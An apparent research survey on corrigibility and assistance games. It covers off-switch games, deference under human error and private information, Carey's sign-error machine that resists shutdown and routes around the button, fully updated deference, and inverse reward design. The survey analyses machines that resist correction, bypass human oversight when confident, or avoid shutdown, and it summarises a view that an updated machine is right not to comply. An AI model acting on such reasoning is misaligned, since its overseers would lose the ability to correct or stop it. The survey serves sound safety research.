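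"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human never errs. If the human never errs, every set of reward weights that fits the orders so far ranks the current order first, and so does the average of those weights. If the human sometimes errs, the robot can earn more reward than it would by always obeying, but only by sometimes disobeying. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best action. A less reliable human leaves the robot more to gain in the end, but the robot also learns more slowly because the orders are noisier.

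This justifies disobedience only if the robot's model is right. Milli and colleagues simulated robots with the wrong list of features. A robot that lacked some of the features the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that followed every order. A robot with superfluous features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than one that followed every order. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

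They also found an advantage in a cruder method of inference, in which the robot adopts the single best-fitting set of weights. This robot follows the human's first order whenever any weights could justify it, and its actions don't change if it wrongly guesses how noisy the human is. Neither is true of the ideal Bayesian robot, whose prior can outweigh the order.

The first of these properties lets the robot detect when its model is too simple. Suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the two features in its model. No weights make the middle action strictly best, so a human who orders it has either made a mistake or cares about something the robot can't represent. In the simulations, the robot obeyed all of its first ten orders and checked separately whether some set of weights could justify each one. If too few passed, it kept obeying. This recovered much of the loss from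 missing features and did no lasting harm when the features were complete.

### Deferring is not the same as listening

The example allows an error rate as high as 25% because its machine is fairly unsure. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a more confident assistant, Rob, who is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Waiting for an infallible answer is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Alice accepts nine times out of ten and the hotel is then worth 45 on average. Here $\mathbb{E}|U|$ is 41, so Rob stops deferring when the error rate rises above 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. A bad phone line could cause that many errors, and so could a person who lies about what they want or deceives themselves. Neth points out that, for any positive error rate, a sufficiently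 confident machine will go ahead without asking.

The limit depends on which choices Alice gets wrong. If she follows Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$, she gives the wrong answer about 1.4% of the time, which is over Neth's limit. But nearly all her mistakes concern hotels whose value is close to zero, so they reduce the payoff by about 0.02 on average, and Rob still does better to wait. Neth's threshold is right for misheard answers and lies, which can be just as common when a great deal is at stake, but it is too strict for people who err mainly when the options are close in value.

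Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening, which the original game treats as the same. A machine that defers commits to doing what the human says, while one that listens hears the answer and then chooses whether to follow it. The result that free information can't hurt on average applies only to listening. At an error rate of 2%, listening is worth 40 to Rob and deferring slightly less, because Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said. A machine can therefore value human feedback and ask for it, but still ignore it.

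One reply is that Rob is right to behave like this. If the machine has good grounds for its confidence and the human's answers are unreliable, overruling the human is in the human's interest, as with the toddler. Neth accepts that for a machine with a reasonable prior. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write down the right reward function, since people could always stop the machine. Once signals can mislead, whether people can stop it depends on the prior. Designers then have to specify a good prior over human preferences instead, which is presumably as hard as writing down a good reward function. I find no answer to this in the original model.

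Neth's other objection is that a machine may not value information. The standard proof that it should, by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967, applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. Some alternative decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and agents that follow them sometimes prefer not to receive evidence, because it can mislead them. Designers might choose such a theory because many people are cautious in this way. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, and a sensible machine would allow for faults in its own reasoning. Neth argues that if it gives any probability to updating incorrectly, there will be some situation in which it should turn down free information.

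That last result proves only that such situations exist, and they might be very rare. Neth responds that a single failure to defer could be irreversible. For example, a confident machine might, without asking, carry out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A proof of safety therefore needs strong assumptions that may not hold for real machines, because very little can be proved from weaker ones.

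### When both sides have private information

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the human perfectly rational but lets each side see something the other doesn't. In its File Deletion Game, a person wants to delete some files and an assistant has code to do it. The person's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the person knows which. The code is equally likely to be legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. The table gives the payoff from running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

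| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. A person with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 from running the code and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 expects +2 and accepts. The four cases are equally likely, so the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. When asked, the person still refuses on version 1.0 and accepts on version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best the two can achieve. Waiting helped in the original game partly because the human knew better than the machine whether an action was good, but here the person can't tell harmless code from code that will crash the computer.

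If the human or the machine already knows everything the other's observations would reveal, the better-informed one can make every decision. The machine can therefore always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, even if neither knows the whole truth, but it has no reason to defer to a human who knows nothing more than it does.

Garber and colleagues use a second version of the game to prove that the machine does not always defer more when the human knows more. This version has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code.

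| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant's best plan is always to wait. The person accepts on version 2 and refuses on version 1, which gives an expected payoff of 6/6 = 1. Running code A without asking would add the cases worth +1 and −2, which is a net loss.

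If the person can now see the full version number, someone with version 1.1 will accept, because the average of −2 and +3 is positive. If the assistant always waits, the pair's expected payoff is 7/6. But since the person already lets code A run on version 1.1, running it unasked loses nothing more there and gains the +1 on version 1.0. This raises the expected payoff to 8/6, so the assistant now waits only with code B. The extra information has made both of them better off while reducing the person's control.

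Communication can solve the problem or make it worse. In the File Deletion Game, if the assistant could report the type of code, the person would choose correctly every time, for an expected payoff of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the machine can report everything it sees. It is not guaranteed to work when the machine can report only some of it, and they construct games in which adding one possible message takes the machine from always deferring to almost never deferring. The effect does not depend on the person inferring something from being asked, since in both file games a person who ignores that clue gives the same answers.

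The machine bypasses the human only when that raises the human's own payoff. Garber and colleagues still see a reason to worry, because the payoff in the model may leave out part of what the person wants. A machine that avoids oversight to raise that payoff may then be doing harm. They leave open how often games like theirs occur in practice.

### Learning from people who cannot compare

Neither the original game nor Neth's version explains how the machine arrived at its beliefs about $U$. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, fill this gap. Before the machine moves, the human sends it a set of choices between pairs of options. The machine fits a probability distribution over utility functions to these choices, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. The human may be "boundedly rational",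 which here means that noise can reverse a choice between options of similar value. Their results agree with those of the original game:

| | Machine certain of the utilities | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is best |
| Boundedly rational human | Deferring is never best | Depends on the amounts of noise and uncertainty |

They checked this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices as data. A machine that fitted a single best utility function never deferred. Three machines that kept a distribution, two of them by rough approximation, all deferred some of the time and behaved similarly. This is compatible with the result from Milli and colleagues, whose single-estimate robot was the most obedient of all at first, because the timing differs. Their robot has already heard the order when it makes its estimate, while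 the machine in this game has to decide whether to hear from the human.

Benavoli and colleagues add a penalty for communication. A machine that is certain then never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because without the penalty deferring could at best tie with deciding for itself. In the ±4 example with an infallible human, the machine would stop deferring if the penalty were above 1.

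Their more original point concerns options that a person can't rank. Someone choosing between a job with better pay and a job nearer to family may have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If a questionnaire requires an answer, they may pick one job today and the other next week. The machine will treat the reversal as noise and the rational person as unreliable, which weakens its reason to defer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback routinely forces choices like this.

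Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that neither option is better, and having the machine learn several utility functions at once. They prove that deferring to a rational human is then never dominated, meaning that no alternative beats it. But when the utility functions conflict, the machine can't rank its own options either, and Benavoli and colleagues say that it remains undecided. Deferring is therefore always permissible for such a machine, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the machine will defer.

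They also defend the off-switch game against objections similar to Neth's. One objection is that exact Bayesian updating is intractable, but they reply that approximations are good enough, and the simulations support this as far as they go. Another is that people lie. They reply that a person gains nothing by misleading a machine that serves that person's interests, unless the person can foresee their own later mistake. A third is that a machine will never have perfect access to human preferences, to which they reply that their model includes human error from the start. It does, but the relevant cell of the table is "depends", which is also Neth's conclusion. They concede that how a machine should keep revising its beliefs over time is an open problem. They also concede that different beliefs about the world, as in the games of Garber and colleagues, undermine the guarantee, and they leave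 the remedy to future work.

### Deference without uncertainty about preferences

If uncertainty makes deference conditional, a designer might reward deference directly. Benavoli and colleagues suggest something of the kind for emergency shutdown: the machine should rank compliance with a shutdown command above any amount of success at its task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, develops this approach furthest. The aim is corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, and the machine doesn't need to be unsure what people want. It maximizes a weighted sum of five scores, in descending order of weight:

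1. deference, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting unasked or switching itself off;
2. keeping the off switch in working order;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding side effects that close off future options;
5. success at the task.

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of deference. In the ±4 example, a human who answers at random makes waiting worth 1 and acting worth 2, so the machine in the original game would act. Nayebi's machine waits, even though it loses one point of task reward. It waits regardless of what information either side has, so giving the human more information can't reduce its deference as it did in the file games.

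A drawback is that this machine would defer to the toddler too. Nayebi proves that a corrigible machine can leave people worse off on average, and that a beneficial one need not be corrigible. To show that his design does benefit people, he has to assume that shutdown is safe and that the human switches the machine off whenever the human's evidence favors doing so. The second assumption is close to the original game's assumption that the human is rational. Human error could make the machine in that game stop deferring, whereas Nayebi's machine keeps deferring, so human error leads to bad outcomes instead.

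The design also needs a reliable measure of each score. For truthfulness, for instance, Nayebi suggests tests of factual accuracy. He proves that in a single decision the probability of a failure grows at most in proportion to the errors in the learned scores and in the machine's planning. He extends the result to machines that act over many steps and create other agents, but only if the safety margins between the weights exceed a quantity that grows with the discount factor $\gamma$. This condition is severe. Since none of the four safety weights is smaller than the fourth, it can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9, which means that a reward one step ahead counts for less than a ninth of the same reward now. The theorem gives no bound for machines that give future rewards more weight.

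## When the true reward is missing from the candidates

Most results on deference assume that the true reward is in the machine's candidate set. When Milli and colleagues broke this assumption by removing features that the human cared about, their robots disobeyed too often. More evidence cannot fix the problem, because under Bayes' rule a reward function that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. The machine instead settles on the wrong candidate that best fits the evidence.

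### A sign error and a shutdown button

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines the effects of one programming error in a series of small games. A parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The machine can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky action worth 2 if $\theta = 0$ and −50 if $\theta = 1$. The human recommends an action before the machine moves, and the machine assumes that the human errs less than 1% of the time. A correctly programmed machine can therefore infer $\theta$ from the human's recommendation, and follows that recommendation.

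In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the machine score the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$, which is 2 or 54. This machine has the right prior over $\theta$ and still treats the recommendation as evidence, but it takes the risky action anyway because that action scores above 1 under both of its candidates. In the 5% of cases where the machine is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The other cases yield 2 when $\theta$ is 0, and 1 when a working machine learns that $\theta$ is 1, so the best possible total is 1 + 0.45 − 2.5 = −1.05.

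Carey then adds a shutdown button. Once the machine has started the risky course, the human can order it to stop, and stopping is worth 0. The faulty machine carries on. It expects 2 or 54 from continuing, and nothing it could learn about $\theta$ would make 0 better, so it attributes the order to human error. In the off-switch game, a machine gains nothing by waiting if it is certain that its action does no harm. The sign error makes this machine certain of that, even though it is still unsure about $\theta$.

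If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can again gain on average, for example by recommending the safe action and ordering a shutdown if the machine starts on the risky one. This yields 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. A human who lets the risky action go ahead when $\theta$ is 0 would average 1.45. But the gain disappears if the machine can reach the risky outcome by a route that avoids the button. Because the machine would have to obey an order to stop, it takes the other route, and the loss of 2.5 returns.

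Carey tries several repairs to this last game:

| Repair | Faulty machine when $\theta$ is 1 | Result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| None | Avoids the button | Expected loss |
| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working machine | 0 |
| Shutdown pays what the machine would otherwise expect, and the detour has a small cost | Accepts shutdown | 0.9 is possible |
| Same payment, but the detour has a small benefit | Avoids the button | Expected loss |

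The last two rows use utility indifference, an idea from Stuart Armstrong that compensates the machine for shutting down so that it neither seeks nor avoids the button. Its success here depends on small details; for example, a machine that could find another use for the button's parts would have a reason to avoid shutdown. Carey also considers making the machine exactly indifferent between the two routes, but then its preferences no longer determine what it does.

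The 10% error rate and the loss of 50 are illustrative. If a fraction $q$ of machines is faulty, the game without a button is worth $1.5 - 25.5q$, which is positive for $q$ below about 5.9%. But a faulty machine ignores the order to stop whatever $q$ is, and the kind of error matters more than how common it is. A sign error on a large term leaves the machine with no candidate under which stopping is best. If it gave a reasonable prior to even one candidate that made the risky action harmful, an order to stop would be strong evidence for that candidate, and the machine would have a reason to comply even though its candidate set was wrong.

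Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first few orders and checks whether its model can explain them. Carey describes an error that this check misses, in which the robot stores a better action and a worse one as the same action. The human always picks the better one, so the robot predicts every choice correctly, relies on its model and performs the worse action from then on. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every later order to do so.

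Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little code as possible. A small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, would override the rest of the machine. The machine would need a slight incentive to keep this module and none to damage or avoid it, even if its prior or reward function were wrong. Carey thinks this is feasible within CIRL but does not construct an example. Nayebi's design partly meets this goal by scoring deference and the state of the off switch separately from the task. A sign error in those scores would still be disastrous, but a +1 for waiting is much easier to check than a prior over everything people might want.

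Benavoli and colleagues explain why an ordinary bonus for shutdown fails. A machine that always prefers the button pressed will try to get it pressed, and one that always prefers it unpressed will try to prevent that. They instead have the machine prefer shutting down if the human has told it to, and staying on otherwise. However, this rule alone would not stop a machine from going where no order can reach it, which was the problem in Carey's game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) has no candidate set. It models when a person with limited time should supervise a machine, and the machine does not learn what the person wants.

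### Learning first and refusing to stop

Carey's machine resists because of a bug, but a machine without bugs may also resist, because of what it expects to learn. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives an example with three equally likely candidates for what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. Suppose the result is worth 10 if the machine pursues the true candidate and 0 if it pursues a wrong one. Without the machine, people achieve 6, because they know what they want but are less capable.

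If the machine has to guess now, it can expect about 3.3, so it prefers to let people switch it off and take over. With a thousand equally likely candidates, guessing would be worth only 0.01, and the machine would hand over to people even if they could achieve almost nothing. This is why one might expect very uncertain machines to be very deferential.

But the machine can also stay on, watch and question people until it knows which candidate is true, and then pursue that one for a result of 10. It can foresee that it will eventually have nothing left to learn from people, so it has a reason to resist shutdown today. This is the problem of fully updated deference. Learning first is worth more than 6 as long as the machine can identify the true candidate more than 60% of the time.

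Designers can't easily avoid this problem by making the target harder to learn. The machine prefers human control only if it expects people to do well under whichever candidate reward is true. If people would act differently under different candidates, the machine can learn the target from their behaviour. If they would act the same way under all of them, and do well, the machine can do the same thing and probably do it better.

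Now suppose that people want something not among the three candidates, and that pursuing any of the three is worth 0 to them.

| Plan | Machine's estimate | Result if the true reward is in the set | Result if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess now | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Shut down | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Learn first | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The machine's estimates are the same whether or not the true reward is among the candidates, so it resists shutdown either way. People gain 4 from its resistance if the true reward is included and lose 6 if it is missing.

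A designer who gives probability $p$ to the set containing the true reward should let the machine continue if $10p > 6$, which means $p$ must be above 0.6. If a wrong optimum were worth −50, as in Carey's games, $p$ would have to be above 0.93. The machine cannot do this calculation itself, because it gives no probability to rewards outside its set, which in effect fixes $p$ at 1.

### Is the updated machine right to continue?

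Some defenders of assistance games accept all this and don't consider it a fault. If the candidate set and the observation model are right, a machine that has finished learning knows what people want and can provide more of it than they can. Switching it off would then be a mistake, and people would be better off if it didn't comply. The machine would also have good reason to take its time learning. With a billion years ahead of it, it could reasonably spend a thousand of them on a single fact about human values if that fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the outcome. On this view, people want an off switch mainly because they expect to make errors in the set or the model, and reward uncertainty doesn't protect against those errors.

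The two sides agree about what the machine would do but disagree about how likely the errors are and how bad the results would be. Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued about this in the *Astral Codex Ten* exchange. Russell, who co-authored the assistance-game papers and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, replied that a machine becomes certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gives zero probability to everything better. He added that if the candidate set lacks the true reward but contains one that is "0.1% different", people still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

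Whether that is right depends on what "0.1% different" means. Let $U$ be the true utility and $U'$ the machine's, and suppose that they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on *every* outcome. If $x^*$ is the best outcome under $U$ and $x'$ the best under $U'$, then

$$U(x') \ge U'(x') - \varepsilon \ge U'(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge U(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

On a scale from 0 to 10, if $U'$ is within $\varepsilon = 0.01$ of $U$ on every outcome, people lose at most 0.02 and Russell is right. But $U'$ might match $U$ exactly on 999 outcomes out of 1,000 and score the last one at 11 when its true value is 0. The machine will then pick that outcome. Data about ordinary life can make a learned reward accurate on ordinary outcomes, but a powerful optimiser searches for whatever scores highest, however strange. Russell's reply therefore requires the learned reward to be accurate everywhere, and he doesn't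 explain how to achieve that.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He argued that, with any learning rule that anyone can currently state, the machine's average utility at that point would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He gave no derivation, and the claim seems too strong. Some facts about human values, such as that people do not want to be killed, appear in almost every kind of evidence, and a learning rule would have to be very bad to miss them. But his case for an off switch requires only that the set of candidates might be wrong in a way that matters and that the machine would then resist correction.

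### Noticing that no candidate fits

A machine might do better if it could detect when all its candidates were wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* with a robot arm that carries a cup across a table and learns from people's pushes. Suppose a person pushes the arm sideways because it is too close to her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it does have one for distance from the table, and the push happens to bring the cup slightly closer to the table. The robot therefore infers that she wants the cup lower. Robots with a full Bayesian posterior make the same mistake, because the posterior only compares the candidates with one another and doesn't test whether any of them is right.

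Their remedy compares the push with the easiest one that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about. If $u_H$ is the person's push, $u^*_H$ the easiest equivalent and $k$ the number of dimensions of the robot's actions (seven here), the robot estimates

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\|u_H\|^2 - \|u^*_H\|^2\right)}$$

This is the $\beta$ of Boltzmann rationality, estimated separately for each correction. Suppose the push has a squared effort of 5. If the easiest equivalent push has a squared effort of 4.5, $\hat\beta$ is 7 and the correction makes sense. If the easiest equivalent push has a squared effort of 1, $\hat\beta$ is about 0.9, and the person probably had something else in mind. The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability that the correction concerns something in its model, and learns less from the correction when that probability is low.

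Twelve people tested the robot on four tasks. When they corrected something outside its candidate set, the robot ended up significantly closer to the motion they wanted than one that learned from every push, but there was no significant difference when they corrected something inside the set. Participants also reported less unintended learning. However, Bobu and colleagues first had to collect examples of both kinds of correction so that the robot could tell them apart. And when the robot can't explain a push, it learns less from it but still doesn't find out what the person wanted.

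This kind of check is weakest with rich candidate sets, where designers would most like to use it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the method and notes that a rich set nearly always contains something that explains the evidence fairly well, so the robot mistakes a missing reward for slight noise. Enlarging the set makes the true reward less likely to be missing, but also makes its absence harder to notice. The robot also cannot tell a fault in the candidate set from a fault in its model of how people behave.

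Even a very large set of candidate rewards can omit the true one. The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues considered only arrangements of blocks as candidates, so none of them could represent a player who wanted to enjoy building the roof without help.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the candidates change during a conversation. In its open-universe assistance games, a collection of goals written in plain English replaces the single fixed $\theta$. Someone shopping for a cake might begin with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "no dairy". A language model proposes goals, removes those that no longer fit and compares the rest in pairs. Each goal set gets a score based on its wins and losses, which the assistant uses to estimate how likely that set is.

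One of their tests separates choosing among candidates from generating them. On 30 multiple-choice questions, the pairwise method picked the right answer every time when it was among 20 candidates. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, and the right answer might not be among them, accuracy fell to 33%. Every other method in that test scored between 27% and 37%, including a model that simply answered the question. The drop is weak evidence of how often an assistant would miss a user's goal, because the questions did not concern anyone's preferences and a model that doesn't know an answer is unlikely to propose it. But it does show that a good ranking method helps little when the right candidate may be missing.

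In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of the method matched or beat assistants that kept no list of goals, as judged by language models. Users could also read the list and see what the assistant had misunderstood, which is an advantage over a vector of weights.

### Values that may not fit any reward function

So far we have assumed that a true reward exists and that designers might leave it out of the candidates. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that no reward function fully captures what people value. If this is right, no set of candidates contains the true reward, however large the set is.

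A reward function scores one state and action at a time, so it can't express the value of keeping a promise unless the state records that someone made one. Designers can add this to the state, but they have to know in advance which parts of the past matter. A utility function over whole histories avoids this problem, but it can fit past behavior without helping to predict future choices. For example, if someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else fits the purchases perfectly but is useless for predicting what the person would like next.

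Benavoli and colleagues raised a deeper difficulty, which is that people can't rank some options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A reward function has to give each option a number. If it gives both 7, because the person prefers neither, then a slightly higher salary abroad raises that option to 7.1, and the function ranks moving above staying. Yet someone torn between freedom and security may well be just as torn after a small raise. A machine that averages over many reward functions has the same problem, because the average also ranks every option. It might steer the person towards one country before they have made up their mind.

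People's values also change. If they change because people learn something, a machine can aim at what people would want if they were better informed. But people sometimes set out to change what they value, for example by practising an art so that they come to appreciate it. In that case, neither the earlier nor the later preferences are better informed in the relevant sense, and no fixed $\theta$ describes both.

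Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, directs the objection specifically at assistance games, which can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. Spizzirri relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. On that view, there is no correct weighting for the machine to discover. Spizzirri still considers these systems' acceptance of correction a real improvement.

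Defenders can reply that a model may be useful without being literally true. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant much of this. They think a single reward is adequate for bounded systems in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. They also accept that uncertainty about the utility function may prevent some dangerous incentives. Their objection applies mainly to general assistants that work for the same person over long periods and many areas of life.

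Another reply is to change the mathematics, as Benavoli and colleagues do by using several utility functions. Spizzirri objects that this only postpones the problem, since the machine must eventually choose one action. It can apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask the person, and asking every time is impractical. But people with conflicting values face the same choice and manage to act. An assistant could leave the hard choices to its user and handle the rest. This would be workable if hard choices were a small share of the total, but nobody has measured that share.

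The open-universe games of Ma and colleagues allow goals to change, but their reward is still a single number, the count of current goals that the assistant has satisfied. Avoiding dairy therefore counts as much as buying the right brand of sugar, even for a user with a dairy allergy.

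## Inverse reward design: the written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function can only cover the situations they have in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the true reward, not as its definition. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to drive to a target and expects it to encounter dirt paths and lawns. Her reward function favours quick routes, and dirt over grass. Later the robot comes to a stretch of lava, which her reward function does not penalise.

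If the robot takes the written reward literally, it drives into the lava. But the designer tested her reward only in places without lava, where adding a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour, so the missing penalty isn't evidence that she doesn't mind lava. Inverse reward design (IRD) captures this reasoning in one assumption, that the designer is more likely to write a given reward (the proxy) if the behaviour it leads to in the *training* environment earns more *true* reward.

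People interpret speech in a similar way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, a listener infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. An IRD robot compares the reward it received with others that the designer could have written. The designer had no reason to mention lava, so the robot infers nothing from its omission.

This only works if the robot knows where the designer tested. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. An agent with that model would have no reason to trust the proxy on grass and doubt it on lava.

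### From a written reward to a posterior

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use linear rewards. A trajectory $\xi$ has features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and its reward is the weighted sum $w^\top \phi(\xi)$. Let $w^*$ be the true weights, $\tilde w$ the weights that the designer wrote and $\tilde M$ the training environment. The robot works out how it would behave in $\tilde M$ if it optimised $\tilde w$, and $\tilde\phi$ stands for the average features of that behaviour. The observation model is then

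$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right)$$

This is Boltzmann rationality with whole reward functions as the options, and $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at choosing among them. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for a candidate $w$ is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \phi_v\right) dv$$

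where $\phi_v$ stands for the features of the behaviour that an alternative proxy $v$ would have produced.

The constant $\tilde Z(w)$ makes the robot's inference depend on the rewards that the designer could have written but didn't. Suppose she can write only two. Reward A sends the robot along the dirt path, and reward B sends it across the lawn. If she wants to protect the lawn, the dirt route is worth 3 to her and the lawn route 1. If she doesn't care about the lawn, both are worth 3. With $\beta = 1$, a designer who cares writes A with probability $e^3/(e^3+e^1) = 0.88$, and one who doesn't care writes it with probability 0.5. If the robot starts with even odds and receives A, its probability that she cares about the lawn rises to 0.64. Without $\tilde Z(w)$, the robot would learn nothing from A, because the dirt route is worth 3 whether or not she cares, so both possibilities would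 score $e^3$.

In this example, $\tilde Z(w)$ has two terms. In a realistic problem it covers every reward function the designer might have written, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find the resulting behaviour. A reward with 50 weights, each limited to two values, would require solving about $10^{15}$ planning problems. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable.

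Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a finite sample of alternative proxies. The robot plans once for each and reuses the results for every candidate. The sum worked better when it also included the candidate itself as a possible proxy. The other approximation replaces the integral over proxies with one over trajectories:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp\left(w^\top \phi(\xi)\right) d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

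This approximation turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot plans in the training environment with the written reward, records the average features of the resulting behaviour and treats them as if they came from $\beta$ expert demonstrations. A robot that assumes a more skilful designer acts as if it had seen more demonstrations. The approximation loses little, since even the exact posterior depends on the written reward only through the behaviour it produces in training.

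Training contains no lava, so the lava feature is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and in every $\phi_v$, and the lava weight drops out of both the numerator and the constant in the formula. If that weight is independent of the others under the prior, reading the reward doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

### Why the robot plans for the worst case

Suppose the prior gives equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. They remain equally likely after the robot receives the designer's reward. In deployment, the direct route to the target crosses one cell of lava, and a detour around it reduces the reward by 2.

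| Lava weight | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| +10 | +10 | −2 |
| Mean | 0 | −2 |
| Worst case | −10 | −2 |

A robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava. Maximising the average reward over the candidates is the same as maximising reward under their mean weights, and the mean lava weight is 0, so the inference doesn't change what the robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a set of weights from its posterior and choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across that set, which leads it to take the detour.

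Planning with the mean fails here partly because the prior is symmetric. If −10 had a probability of one half and the other two weights one quarter each, the mean lava weight would be −2.5, and a robot that maximises expected reward would also go round the lava. A designer who thinks unfamiliar things are usually bad could put that belief in the prior. A robot that plans for the worst case doesn't need these probabilities, but its choice then depends on the range of candidate weights. If the lowest lava weight in the set were −1, the cautious robot would drive through the lava too.

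The robot would do better still if it could ask what the weight is. With a reliable answer, it would take the detour when the weight is −10 and the direct route otherwise, for an average of (−2 + 0 + 10)/3, or about 2.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be the most important use of the posterior.

Planning for the worst case has a technical problem that planning for the mean does not. A reward function's zero point is arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every route doesn't change which route is best. But adding a different amount for each candidate reward function can change which route has the best worst case. If we subtract from each candidate in the table the score it gives the direct route, the direct route scores 0 under every candidate, and the detour scores 8, −2 and −12. Each candidate still ranks the two routes the same way, but the worst case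 is now 0 for the direct route and −12 for the detour, so the cautious robot takes the direct route through the lava.

The rule therefore needs a reference point, some outcome to which every candidate gives the same value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three:

- the robot's starting state, so that a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is;
- the average features of its behaviour in training, so that it tends to reproduce that behaviour;
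- a total over all possible trajectories, so that it looks for a route that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

Training behaviour worked best. The researchers attribute this to the training and test maps being similar, so the robot could usually find a route like the ones it had taken in training. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation. In the lava example, the starting state and training behaviour both give the answer in the table, because neither involves lava.

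A designer must also choose whether to take the worst case over the whole route or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses two unfamiliar terrains, which one candidate scores at −10 and +10 and another at +10 and −10. If the robot takes the minimum at each step, it scores the route at −20, even though both candidates score the whole route at 0. But the step-by-step minimum was much more reliable in the experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because the robot has only a limited sample of weights. With the step-by-step minimum, one sampled candidate that penalises lava is enough to keep the robot off it, whereas with the whole-route minimum, a single candidate has to contain the worst case for every terrain at once.

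### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in *Lavaland*, a set of randomly generated grid maps. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured failure as the share of runs in which the robot enters a lava cell.

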